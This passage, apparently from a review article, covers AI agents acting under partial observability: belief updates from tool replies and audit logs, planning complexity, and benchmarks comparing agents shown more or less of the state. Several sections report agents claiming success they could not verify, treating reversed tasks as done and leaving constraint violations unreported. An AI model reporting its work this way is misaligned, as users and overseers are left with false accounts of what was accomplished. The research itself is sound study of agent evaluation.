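The limit also caps scores. Suppose the agent has neither a read-back nor a remedy, and the grader passes a run only if the database holds the new value. Then even a perfect agent fails one run in five. If it ends each run by asserting that the change is in place, a fifth of its claims are false successes, and no better reasoning would have told it which fifth. It could, however, report truthfully that the tool confirmed the update and that it had no way to check. (How often real tools give misleading confirmations is a separate, empirical question.)

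Another channel of information does help. If the harness displayed a running score that dropped by 20 after each reversal, the agent would know at once. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the reward as a function of the observations, so that it cannot reveal more about the hidden state than the observations do.

### What an event log can and cannot establish

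For the update formula an event log is one more observation, and its worth depends on how the probability of its contents differs between states. Suppose the log in the example shows a reversal with probability c and never contains a false entry. If the agent finds no entry, its belief in a reversal becomes

0.2(1 − c) / [0.2(1 − c) + 0.8].

When the log is empty, the agent's belief that a reversal happened should be 0 if the log is complete and 0.02 if it records 90% of reversals. If it records half of them, the belief should be 0.11, which is still too high to ignore. If the programmers never wrote code to log the rule's actions, c, the share of reversals recorded, is 0 and the belief stays at 0.2. The agent can't tell which case applies from the log alone, because a missing entry looks the same whether nothing happened or nobody recorded it. It has to learn c from documentation or by comparing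 the log with the record.

If the log includes the relevant events, their order can answer questions that the replies alone can't. Suppose the agent writes a new value and a colleague writes the old one at about the same time. Both may receive "success", but the record holds the value from the later write, which the log can identify. The agent can also use time stamps to judge how strong its evidence is. If a rule that could undo the change runs once an hour, finding the new value after a minute is weak evidence that it will last, while finding it after two hours is much stronger evidence.

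A log may also include causes. An entry such as "restored by validation rule" helps an agent decide what to do next, because the rule will probably reject the same value again, whereas a colleague's accidental edit probably won't recur. The word "slip" in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game is useful in a similar way. A program still generates such labels, so a careful agent would allow for the chance that they are wrong.

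Without a label identifying the cause, the order of events does not establish it. Suppose the log shows that the agent changed an address, a rule ran, and the old address came back. The rule may have restored the address, or a nightly import may have restored it and also triggered the rule, which did nothing. Both explanations are consistent with the same three log entries in the same order. The agent may be able to find out which is right by repeating the change when no import is running. If it cannot vary either the rule or the import, and the two always occur together, it cannot tell which one restored the address.

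### How hard is it to choose well?

The record example takes only a few lines of arithmetic because it has two states and few steps. The number of conditional plans grows very fast as steps are added. In the tiger problem, a two-step plan consists of a first action and a second action for each of the two sounds, which makes 3³ = 27 plans. With four steps, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. An algorithm can discard most of these plans, and Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five of the 27 are ever needed, but no known method limits the growth for every POMDP.

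Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent observes only part of the state. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and all known algorithms for them need exponential time in the worst case. When the agent observes the full state, an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time.

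With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine, for every such environment, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. This matters less for evaluations, which nearly always limit the length of a run. And if later rewards count for less, a long enough finite plan comes arbitrarily close to the optimum.

These results describe the hardest POMDPs, and real tasks often have structure that makes them easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) assumes that different beliefs about the state always lead to clearly different distributions of observations. Under that assumption, its algorithm finds near-optimal plans in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable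 POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with at least a fixed probability ρ, whatever the state. If ρ is 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is at most one in 1,024, so the planner can nearly always work from a short recent history and a distribution over when the last correct guess occurred.

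Their condition concerns how hard it is to compute a plan and does not imply that the agent can learn the state. In the record example, guessing the state by coin toss is right half the time, so ρ is at least 0.5 even if the agent never sees anything except "success". A computer can then easily find the best plan, even though the agent will never know whether its change survived.

Until recently, quasipolynomial time also looked like the best possible. The proof of this lower bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), so the lower bound is no longer supported and faster planning may be possible. The PSPACE-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. Planning has not become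 faster in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

The best achievable score in an evaluation may be impossible to compute. In a small environment like the record example, a designer can calculate it exactly and compare agents with it. In a larger one, a 30% failure rate could come from the agent's mistakes, the limits on what it could observe, or both, and separating these causes takes further experiments.

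### Learning the rules from experience

An agent that has to discover T and O by trial can need a very large amount of experience. Liu and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a combination lock. At each step one action is correct, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, but every observation before the last is the same whether or not the agent has made a mistake. With five actions and ten steps there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations, and the agent can do no better than try them one after another. If the lock clicked after each correct action, the agent would need at most 40 failed attempts, since each failure would eliminate one action at a known position. In the same environment, an agent may therefore need far more attempts if it gets only a score at the end than if it gets a running report of events.

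The *weakly revealing* condition excludes such locks. The observation probabilities form a matrix with a column for each state and a row for each observation. The condition requires the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least some α > 0. This value measures how far the columns are from being linearly dependent. When the condition holds, two mixtures of states with no state in common always produce different distributions of observations. For the two-state record, the "success" reply gives identical columns, so the value is 0. A read-back that is correct 90% of the time gives 0.8, and an exact one gives 1.

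A single observation may provide too little information when several in a row would provide enough, so Liu and colleagues also state the condition for sequences of m observations with actions in between. The corridor satisfies this version with m = 2. Moving east from the three plain cells leads to the goal with probability 0, 0.9 or 0.1, and moving west gives different probabilities.

Their learning algorithm keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, it picks the model whose best policy has the highest predicted reward, and follows that policy. If the policy earns less than predicted, the new data are evidence against the model. Under the weakly revealing condition, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and with 1/α. In the m-step version it also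 grows exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. The algorithm is also hard to compute, because choosing the model involves solving a hard planning problem each time.

An agent under evaluation rarely gets many episodes to learn from. To estimate the reversal rate in the record example to within about 10 percentage points, it would need to make about 60 changes and read each one back exactly. In a single run, it has to rely on documentation or what the model learned in training. If neither includes the rule, seeing "success" gives the agent no reason to suspect that one exists.

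## Does showing agents more of the state make them succeed more often?

Several teams have tested agents as Tao and colleagues propose, giving them the same tasks but showing them more or less of the state. The extra information often helps, though sometimes very little. In one case, most of the apparent benefit came from other differences between the two settings.

### A chain of side effects

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison in a test copy of ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage support requests, equipment and staff records. The system contains 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules. A business rule makes a small automatic edit, such as filling in one field from another in the same table, while a workflow runs a longer procedure that can involve several tables. The agent cannot read the business rules or the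 workflows. It works through 108 tools that create, read, update or delete records.

One of the paper's examples concerns company equipment. Each employee has a clearance level, each asset requires one, and nobody may receive an asset above their clearance. The agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to an employee, X. Both require exactly the clearance that X has at the start, so the plan looks safe. If X already holds three assets, the following happens:

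1. The agent assigns D to X, and the tool reports success.
2. X now has more than three assets, which triggers a workflow that lowers X's clearance by one level.
3. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away any asset that X is no longer cleared to hold.
4. The agent assigns E to X, and the tool reports success again. E now requires a higher clearance than X has, so the agent has broken the constraint.

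The agent has read nothing that suggests a problem, and it may well tell the user that the task is done. A company could prevent this particular accident by making the software refuse the second assignment. Gupta and colleagues reply that such safeguards are expensive to set up, and that many constraints are temporary or apply only in some cases.

### Adding audit records

The experiment has two settings, which differ in the observation function. In the standard setting, the agent gets only the tool's reply,

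o_tool = Resp(aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

which may be a success message, an error code or a record it asked for. In the other setting it gets

o_audit = (o_tool, Δₜ),

where Δₜ lists what changed in the database during that step, including changes that came from hidden workflows. Each entry is an *audit record* with four parts: the table, the column, the old value and the new value. After the agent assigns D, one record would show X's clearance falling, say from 3 to 2, and an attentive agent would hold back E.

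Still, the records show that the clearance fell, but not which rule lowered it or when that rule will act again. They also arrive after the action, so an agent may discover a rule only by breaking a constraint. The records can be numerous too. In one of the paper's examples, a single operation on a support incident produced 88 records in four tables, even after the researchers had filtered out the system's internal tables, which could have added hundreds more.

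The main test has 50 tasks, with five variants of each of ten templates. A task takes about 13 actions on average. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, the percentage it completed without violating a constraint, and the average cost.

| Model | Completed, replies only | Completed, with audits | No violation, replies only | No violation, with audits | Cost per task, replies only / with audits |
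|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 32 | 2 | 14 | $0.14 / $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 42 | 6 | 16 | $0.41 / $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 58 | 4 | 30 | $1.79 / $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 36 | 8 | 14 | $3.08 / $5.00 |

Every model did better with audit records, at 1.6 to 2.9 times the cost. But there were only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.1's rise from 2% to 14% means it went from one task to seven. Opus 4.5 went from four to seven, which could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.5 went from two to fifteen, which is hard to explain by chance, although the tasks were variants of ten templates and so less varied than 50 unrelated tasks would be.

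Together, the four models completed 59 of 200 tasks when shown only replies, 10 of them without violating a constraint. When shown audit records, they completed 84, 37 of them without a violation. The number of tasks completed with a violation barely changed, from 49 to 47, so the improvement came from tasks completed without one.

Even with the audit records, Sonnet 4.5 failed 70% of tasks and the other models failed about 85%. Gupta and colleagues found that the agents lost track of users and incidents that changed several times, and that they treated a task as complete after a workflow had reversed part of it. The agents generally did not try to undo violations. Some tasks were impossible to complete without a violation. The prompt asked the agents to report such tasks, but no model recognised any of them.

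The records made a larger difference when a model only had to read them. In another 50 tasks, the model received a finished sequence of actions and had to name the constraint that had been broken and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 answered 4% correctly from the tool replies and 42% with the audit records. On sequences with a single violation, four models scored 70 to 80% with audits and 10 to 20% without. They did worse when several constraints were involved, and those sequences were also about twice as long, at 109,000 tokens on average. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

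### Can a model predict the changes itself?

Audit logs can be slow and expensive to use, and reading them often requires special permission. An agent would need them less if it could predict the side effects of its own actions. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models can do this by giving them one to five tool calls, descriptions of the tools and tables, and a few worked examples, then asking which audit records the calls would produce.

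If P is the set of records a model predicts and A is the set that actually appears, its score is

|P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|,

the number of correct predictions divided by the number of different records in the two sets together. A model that predicts four changes, two of them correct, when six really occur scores 2/8, or 25%. On this measure GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. None of them ever predicted the complete set of changes after a single action. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly predicted too few, for example by missing that a new incident also adds rows to a table of performance metrics.

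These scores depend on more than whether models understand the system's behaviour. A prediction counts only if all four parts match, so writing "0" where the database has "False" is an error. In a reverse test, the models saw the audit records and had to reconstruct the calls that produced them. They named the right tool about 80% of the time but got the whole call right only 18 to 28% of the time. Of the wrong user identifiers, 73.5% were usernames in place of the database's internal ID. It is also impossible to deduce from a table's column names that a fourth asset lowers its owner's clearance.

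### Learning the rules by experiment

An agent could also learn the rules through trial and error, then work from tool replies alone. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, from October 2026, describes a harness that does this on World of Workflows. During training, a model reviews earlier runs for unexplained changes and proposes a rule that could explain them. It then tests the rule by acting in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, the system appeared to raise the recorded cost of assets worth more than $10,000. Trials with cheaper assets ruled out this explanation and showed that the system changes the cost when someone creates the asset.

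Rules that pass such tests go into a ledger that the agent consults. The harness also includes a program that checks each proposed action against the company's constraints and can block it or ask for more evidence. This program can miss violations when its information is incomplete. For example, it will approve the assignment of asset E if it has no record that X's clearance fell.

On 20 test tasks without audit records, plain agents safely completed 20 to 35%, depending on the model. With the full harness and its learned rules, the same models safely completed 65 to 80%, at roughly two to five times the cost. When the researchers deleted the learned rules but kept the rest of the harness, the success rate of one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, fell from 75% (15 tasks) to 40% (8 tasks). The researchers also checked the 54 rules that the four models had learned against the real workflows and found that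 49 were fully correct and five missed some of the conditions.

Knowing the rules can make up for not seeing the changes, at least on familiar work. The test tasks were new variants of the same ten task types that the harness had trained on, so a company with other workflows would need its own experiments. Training also used feedback from the evaluator, which a deployed agent would not normally have. The plain agents scored well above the 2 to 8% that older models scored in the standard setting, which suggests that newer models handle sparse replies better, though the task sample and prompts differed.

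### Taking the board away

In World of Workflows, the tool replies leave out facts that the agent cannot infer. A benchmark can also withhold something that the agent could work out for itself. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a set of 119 endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The agent plays Red against a strong chess program, and Red can force checkmate from every starting position.

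In the "Sighted" setting, each message contains the current board and a list of legal moves. The agent can also call commands to view the board, list the legal moves, or try a sequence of moves on a copy. In the "Restricted" setting, the agent sees the board once and can't use the three commands. After that it learns only what moved, what was captured, whether either side is in check, and which pieces remain. Xiangqi has no dice or concealed pieces, so the first board and the list of moves determine every later position, and a perfect player would do equally well in both settings.

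When 12 models could not see the board, the average share of games they won fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, fell from 22.1% to 14.0%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 9.0% to 3.4%. One possible explanation is that language models are bad at keeping track of a hidden board.

However, the two settings also had different prompts. The Sighted prompt described an endgame in which the agent had to find a forced checkmate. The Restricted prompt was a general one for blindfold play, and it described the standard opening position, although the first message showed the real endgame. Many agents evidently played from the position in the prompt. Of the illegal moves tried on the first turn of Restricted games, 70.5% would have been legal from the opening position, compared with 2.6% in Sighted games. A bug in both settings also made the "check" field read "No" even when a king was in check.

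Chai and colleagues then ran a better-controlled experiment with a *2×2 design*, which tests all four combinations of two factors. The factors were whether every message included the refreshed board and legal moves, and whether the agent had the three commands. All four versions had a working check field and used the same endgame prompt, except for the paragraphs describing what the agent could see and do. In each version, Gemini played 20 positions and GPT-5.5 played 21, three times each. The table shows the percentage of games won.

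| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refreshed board and commands | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Refreshed board only | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Commands only | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Neither | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| *Original Restricted setting, same positions* | *20.0* | *9.5* |

Both models won almost as often with neither the refreshed board nor the commands as they did with both. The gaps, 6.7 points for Gemini and 1.6 for GPT-5.5, could be due to chance. This version withholds the board, as the original Restricted setting did, but the models won two to four times as many games as they had there. The main differences were the prompt and the check field, so these probably account for most of the original drop. This comparison is less reliable than those within the new experiment because the games came from separate rounds of testing and GPT-5.5 ran through a different service the second time.

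When the board was refreshed, removing the commands lowered each model's success rate by about 15 points. The agents had hardly ever used the commands for viewing the board or the legal moves, so the drop must come from losing the simulator, which they called on most turns. Without the refreshed board, removing the commands did no measurable harm, and both models won slightly more games. Removing the commands in only one of these conditions would have given a misleading answer about their value. Chai and colleagues don't try to explain the pattern, which is sensible because each percentage is based on about 60 games.

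The commands complicate the other comparison as well. An agent with "view board" can retrieve the board at any time, and both models used the command much more often when the messages left the board out. Only the version with neither feature withholds the board.

The new experiment tested only the two strongest models, on positions that each had already won at least once. Weaker models may depend more on seeing the board. In the original Restricted setting, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited nearly 90% of their games through illegal moves before completing one turn. The misleading prompt may have caused much of this too, but the new experiment did not include either model.

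### Hiding a robot's status messages

*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a similar test with a simulated robot. Its benchmark, WorldLeague, has 60 household and workplace tasks. A model chooses each movement, such as raising an arm by 8 centimetres, and a controller carries it out and reports whether the motion finished or why it stopped. The researchers hid these reports from the model, along with the reasons for failures and hints for recovery. The model still received camera images, the robot's own position, its past commands and measurements of how far it had moved.

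The comparison covered one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on two tasks, with one run per condition. When the robot had to insert an object into a container, the score was 100 with full feedback and 0 without the status messages. With full feedback, Sol declared the task complete at its 41st decision. Without the messages, it reached the limit of 52 decisions, and the grader had still not confirmed the placement. In the other task, which involved moving an object with the help of a mirror, the score was 33.33 with and without the messages.

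The drop in the first task may well be due to the missing messages, but two tasks are too few to establish that. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with a different random seed and the same interface, Sol's score changed on 11 of the 60 tasks. At that rate, the chance that at least one of any two tasks would change is about one in three. Even with the same seed, results can differ between runs. Sol stacked three objects into a stable tower in the main evaluation but failed in another run from the same seed. In that run, the researchers had asked it an extra question at the start and kept its answer out of its later context.

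### Screenshots and page text

For agents that operate websites and desktop software, the designer has to choose how to present the screen. A screenshot shows what a person would see. An *accessibility tree* is a text outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels, originally meant for tools such as screen readers. The page's HTML is much longer and can also describe the layout. These formats differ in which information they include, not only in how much. For example, a tree can name a button whose icon is hard to interpret, while a screenshot can show that a pop-up is covering the button.

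*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several interfaces on 2,910 short web tasks, such as filtering invoices to show late payments in euros. People needed a median of two steps per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks agents completed in three modes that share a harness.

| Model | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Screenshot with numbered elements | Plain screenshot |
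|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

The interface can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5 mini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with the tree but 35 points worse with the plain screenshot. GPT-5.4 did best with the plain screenshot. The tree also came with a screenshot, so the additional text seems to have hindered GPT-5.4 slightly.

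But the modes also differ in how the agent acts. With a tree or numbered elements, the agent clicks on an element by giving its identifier, while with a plain screenshot it has to give the coordinates of the click. GPT-5 mini may have understood the screenshot but missed the button. Guan and colleagues' results don't show whether the difference in success comes from what the agent sees or how it clicks, because no mode combines the tree with clicking by coordinates.

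*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 330 office tasks in ServiceNow, giving them either the accessibility tree or the HTML to read. The agents chose elements by identifier in both cases. The HTML averaged about 57,000 tokens per step, over eight times as many as the tree. Reading the HTML instead of the tree raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 73.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%, but lowered the rate for most of the weaker models. The open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%.

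The HTML included layout details such as which elements lie on top of others, and with it GPT-5.1 made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. Gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that did not exist, which Enomoto and colleagues attribute to the length of the input. The effect of HTML also depended on how much a model reasoned before acting. GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points on a low reasoning setting, half its gain on the high setting. HTML helped most with filtering and sorting lists, and often lowered success at filling in forms.

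In that comparison the tree was an indented outline, while the HTML used tags, so the difference in notation might have explained the result. To test this, Enomoto and colleagues rewrote the tree with tags. GPT-5.1's advantage from HTML shrank from 17.5 points to 13.3, which suggests that most of it came from the HTML's content rather than its notation.

The most informative interface isn't always available. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering several operating systems, can supply both screenshots and accessibility trees, but it reports results only for screenshots because the trees are incomplete or missing in some applications. Using only screenshots makes the comparison between platforms fairer, but the results don't show how much better the same agents would do where a good tree exists.

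### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Chai and colleagues advise changing one feature of the interface at a time. The model version, tasks, starting states, grading and prompt should stay the same, except where the prompt has to describe the feature being tested. That description must be true in every version of the interface, unlike the one in the blindfold prompt.

The actions available to the agent can also affect the comparison. If the agent can fetch the withheld information with a command, the experiment measures whether it does so. Step limits can also favour one version. A fourth mode in ComponentBench, which uses a separate framework with access to the page's code, allows up to 80 actions, while the other modes allow 20. All six models that used this mode did better than with the accessibility tree, four of them by more than 5 points, but the extra actions may be part of the reason.

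Showing an agent more information usually means giving it more text, and long inputs can cause errors. Researchers can check for this by adding the same amount of irrelevant text in the comparison condition. For audit records, that could be a log of changes to unrelated parts of the database. If agents do worse with the irrelevant log than with no log, and better with the real one, then comparing the real log only with no log underestimates the value of the information.

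The choice of tasks can also bias the result. Chai and colleagues selected positions that a model had already won in the Sighted setting, and some of those wins were lucky. GPT-5.5 had won 50.8% of its original Sighted games on the selected positions, but only 39.7% when it played them again with the board and commands. Anyone comparing the original Sighted games with new games without the board would have wrongly attributed this drop to the interface. Chai and colleagues avoided this error by replaying every version, including the one with full information.

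An experiment needs about 140 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. Fifty tasks with one run each are far too few. Running each task three times helps, but repeated runs of one task are less informative than runs of different tasks.

A 2×2 design would also suit World of Workflows, varying whether the agent receives audit records and whether it receives a plain description of the hidden rules. Gupta and colleagues tested agents with and without the records, but not with the description. The harness with learned rules comes close to testing rules without records, but it used other models and added its own checks on each action. Neither study gave agents both the rules and the records. If agents given both still broke constraints, missing information would no longer be a good explanation.

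## When an agent fails, did it misread the situation or act badly on a correct reading?

An agent that breaks a constraint in World of Workflows may have missed the side effect, or it may have read about it in the audit records and continued anyway. The final score is the same for both, but clearer information would help only with the first failure.

In the earlier invented example, a customer record has a 0.2 risk of a hidden reversal. The reversal would mean a loss of 20, and the remedy a loss of 2. This time the agent cannot read the record back. One agent trusts the tool's "success" and does nothing. Another correctly estimates the risk at 0.2 and also does nothing. Both lose 4 on average, but the first misread the situation, while the second failed to act on a correct reading.

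A researcher might compare the agents with a policy that can see the database. That policy buys the remedy only when the rule has struck, so it loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, and each agent falls short of it by 3.6. A perfect agent that cannot see the database would have to buy the remedy every time and lose 2. So 1.6 of each agent's shortfall comes from missing information, and the other 2 comes from a mistake.

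Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, define this split in general. Restated in costs, let b be the agent's belief, a the action it chose, and c(s, a) the cost of that action in state s. The agent's expected regret is R + I, where

R = E_b[c(s, a)] − min over a′ of E_b[c(s, a′)],

I = min over a′ of E_b[c(s, a′)] − E_b[min over a′ of c(s, a′)].

R is the *belief-action gap*, the extra cost of the chosen action compared with the best action under the same belief. I is the value of knowing the state exactly. For the agent with a belief of 0.2, R is 2 and I is 1.6. For the agent that is mistakenly certain the change survived, both are 0, because doing nothing is the best choice under its belief. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher therefore has to find out what the agent believed.

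### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a benchmark designed for this purpose. The agent manages purchasing for an electronics importer that starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal normally costs about $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the following week and is limited to 20 units a week. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. An agent that recognises trouble early can deal with it cheaply by using sea freight.

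Six hidden factors drive the costs: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the destination port, product quality and the state of the canal. Each factor moves at random between normal conditions and one or more kinds of stress. The agent sees only symptoms in a weekly report, and they are hard to read for different reasons:

- Many are noisy. When a backlog begins to build at the port, ships wait a few days longer, but waiting times vary by about that much anyway.
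- The supplier's scorecard is biased and always shows a condition one level better than the truth.
- Canal traffic is ambiguous, because it collapses in the same way in a false alarm and in the first week of a real closure.

The agent can pay $30 to learn the canal's true state or $25 to learn the supplier's. It must also write a rationale with every weekly order, so each run contains 26 statements of what the agent thought was happening.

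The agent's actions don't affect the hidden factors. A random seed fixes all the shocks and noisy readings in advance, so different policies can face the same 26 weeks. Deb and Krishnan selected 50 seeds. Of these, 12 have short, isolated shocks, 15 have a long stretch of port congestion that overlaps with rising demand, and 23 have three or more factors under stress at once.

### A reference policy without inside information

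A reference policy is *privileged* if it uses facts that the agent cannot observe, and *fair* if it works from the agent's own observations. According to Deb and Krishnan, RetailBench, a similar benchmark about running a shop, uses a privileged one that reads fields inside the simulator. Their own reference policy receives the same weekly report as the agent and then does the following:

1. It updates its belief about each factor by Bayes' rule. The factors change independently, so six small beliefs are enough and the program does not need to track every combination.
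2. It draws about 200 possible futures from those beliefs, each running to the end of week 26.
3. It estimates what each of a short list of actions would cost in every one of those futures. The list includes ordering nothing, ordering enough for four or six weeks, and protective measures such as air freight when the estimated risk is high enough.
4. It takes the action with the lowest average cost.

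For example, when the canal is in a state of alert, it closes the next week with probability 0.5 and produces a false alarm with probability 0.2. If the program is sure of the alert and traffic then collapses, it updates the probability of a real closure to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. One more week of traffic shows whether the closure was real, because traffic recovers after a false alarm.

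The agent could not do this calculation, because its prompt describes in words that an alert may or may not lead to a closure but does not give the 0.5 or the 0.2. Deb and Krishnan disclose that their reference policy has this advantage. The policy sees the same observations as the agent but also knows the probabilities, so an agent may fall short of it partly because it doesn't know them.

A second reference policy, the floor, ignores all the symptoms. Every week it orders enough to bring stock and incoming orders up to

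S = μL + zσ√L,

where μ = 20 is average weekly demand, L = 4 weeks is the time an order has to cover, σ = 4 is the spread in demand, and z = 1.67 sets the safety margin. That comes to about 93 units. The *skill score* places the agent's total cost C between those of the two policies:

skill = (C_floor − C_agent) / (C_floor − C_reference).

A skill of 0 matches the floor and 1 matches the fair reference. On one seed, costs were $9,101 for the floor, $6,932 for the reference and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, which gives Claude Sonnet 5 a skill of 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent can score above 1 because the reference policy considers only a few actions and is not optimal. This happened in 33 of the 196 runs that could be scored this way.

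Two further measures use the rationales. *Detection lag* is the number of weeks between the start of a factor's stress and the first rationale in which the agent names that factor as a current problem. The *knowing-doing rate* is the probability that the agent runs out of stock in a week when it has correctly named a stressed factor. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, lists the factors named in each rationale, without access to what really happened.

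### Similar diagnoses, different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each seed, 200 runs in all. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of stress weeks in which the agent ran out of stock.

| Model | Stress periods named | Average lag (weeks) | Mean skill | Seeds cheaper than the floor | Diagnosed weeks | Diagnosed weeks, persistent seeds | Undiagnosed weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
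| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26 | 37 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34 | 43 | 19 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24 | 34 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26 | 40 | 11 |

The models were about equally good at naming hidden problems and usually named them in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek named problems the fastest but still did worse on average than a rule that doesn't use symptoms. DeepSeek beat that rule on more than half of the seeds, so some very expensive runs must have made its average worse.

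The rationales show agents both underreacting and overreacting to disruptions. On one persistent seed, Sonnet noticed the port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it didn't order more because it counted the 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had noticed. The shelves stayed empty from week 21 to week 24, while the reference policy had kept placing modest orders throughout. On another seed, DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units with 117 already on the way, and its skill on that seed was −1.45.

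Both mistakes recurred, and one model could make both. Sonnet finished below the floor on nine of the scored seeds, and on each of them it spent more on air freight than the total amount by which its costs exceeded the floor's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate, although it mentioned the spikes in its rationales.

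### Is naming a problem the same as understanding it?

The knowing-doing rate is hard to interpret as a direct measure of failure to act. Every model ran out of stock more often in the stress weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. When Sonnet refused to order in week 22, for example, a new sea shipment could not have arrived before week 25. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek have the same overall rate, 26%, although their skill scores differ by 0.85. Deb and Krishnan therefore do not rank models by this rate.

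Diagnosis is also measured incompletely, because none of the measures counts false alarms. An agent that named all six factors every week would detect every stress period with a lag of zero. It might also buy a lot of unnecessary protection, which would produce the short lags and high costs seen in Grok and DeepSeek. The grading doesn't settle whether false alarms explain their results. When a second model graded a sample of 100 weeks, it agreed with the first on the truly stressed factors 89% of the time but on the complete list only 43% of the time. Most of the disagreement was in calm weeks, where false alarms would appear.

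An agent may mention congestion in its rationale but guess poorly how long it will last, and the right order depends on that. STOCKTAKE would record this as a correct diagnosis followed by a bad action. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these models notice trouble, but weaker evidence that they forecast it well. It also covers only one product in an artificial world, with one run per model and seed.

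### Reading beliefs from inside the model

A model's written output may differ from the information that determines its action. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for that information with a *linear probe*. This is a simple formula trained to predict some fact from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three open models that played games with hidden information, including a form of poker. In four of five tests, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked. Deb and Krishnan's rationales may therefore understate what the agents had worked out. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that taking the best action given the decoded beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games, which fits STOCKTAKE's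 finding that good information often goes unused. But in these games the models failed at reading the situation as well as acting on it, since their beliefs gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds and drifted away from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines the next step, the comparison of possible actions. In one test, three open models crossed a 5×5 grid while seeing only the adjacent cells. Luo and colleagues scored each move by the remaining distance to the goal on the map revealed so far, so the score relied only on what the agent had seen. In the other test, on a simulated shopping site, they used 40 continuations of the task to estimate the value of clicking on a product.

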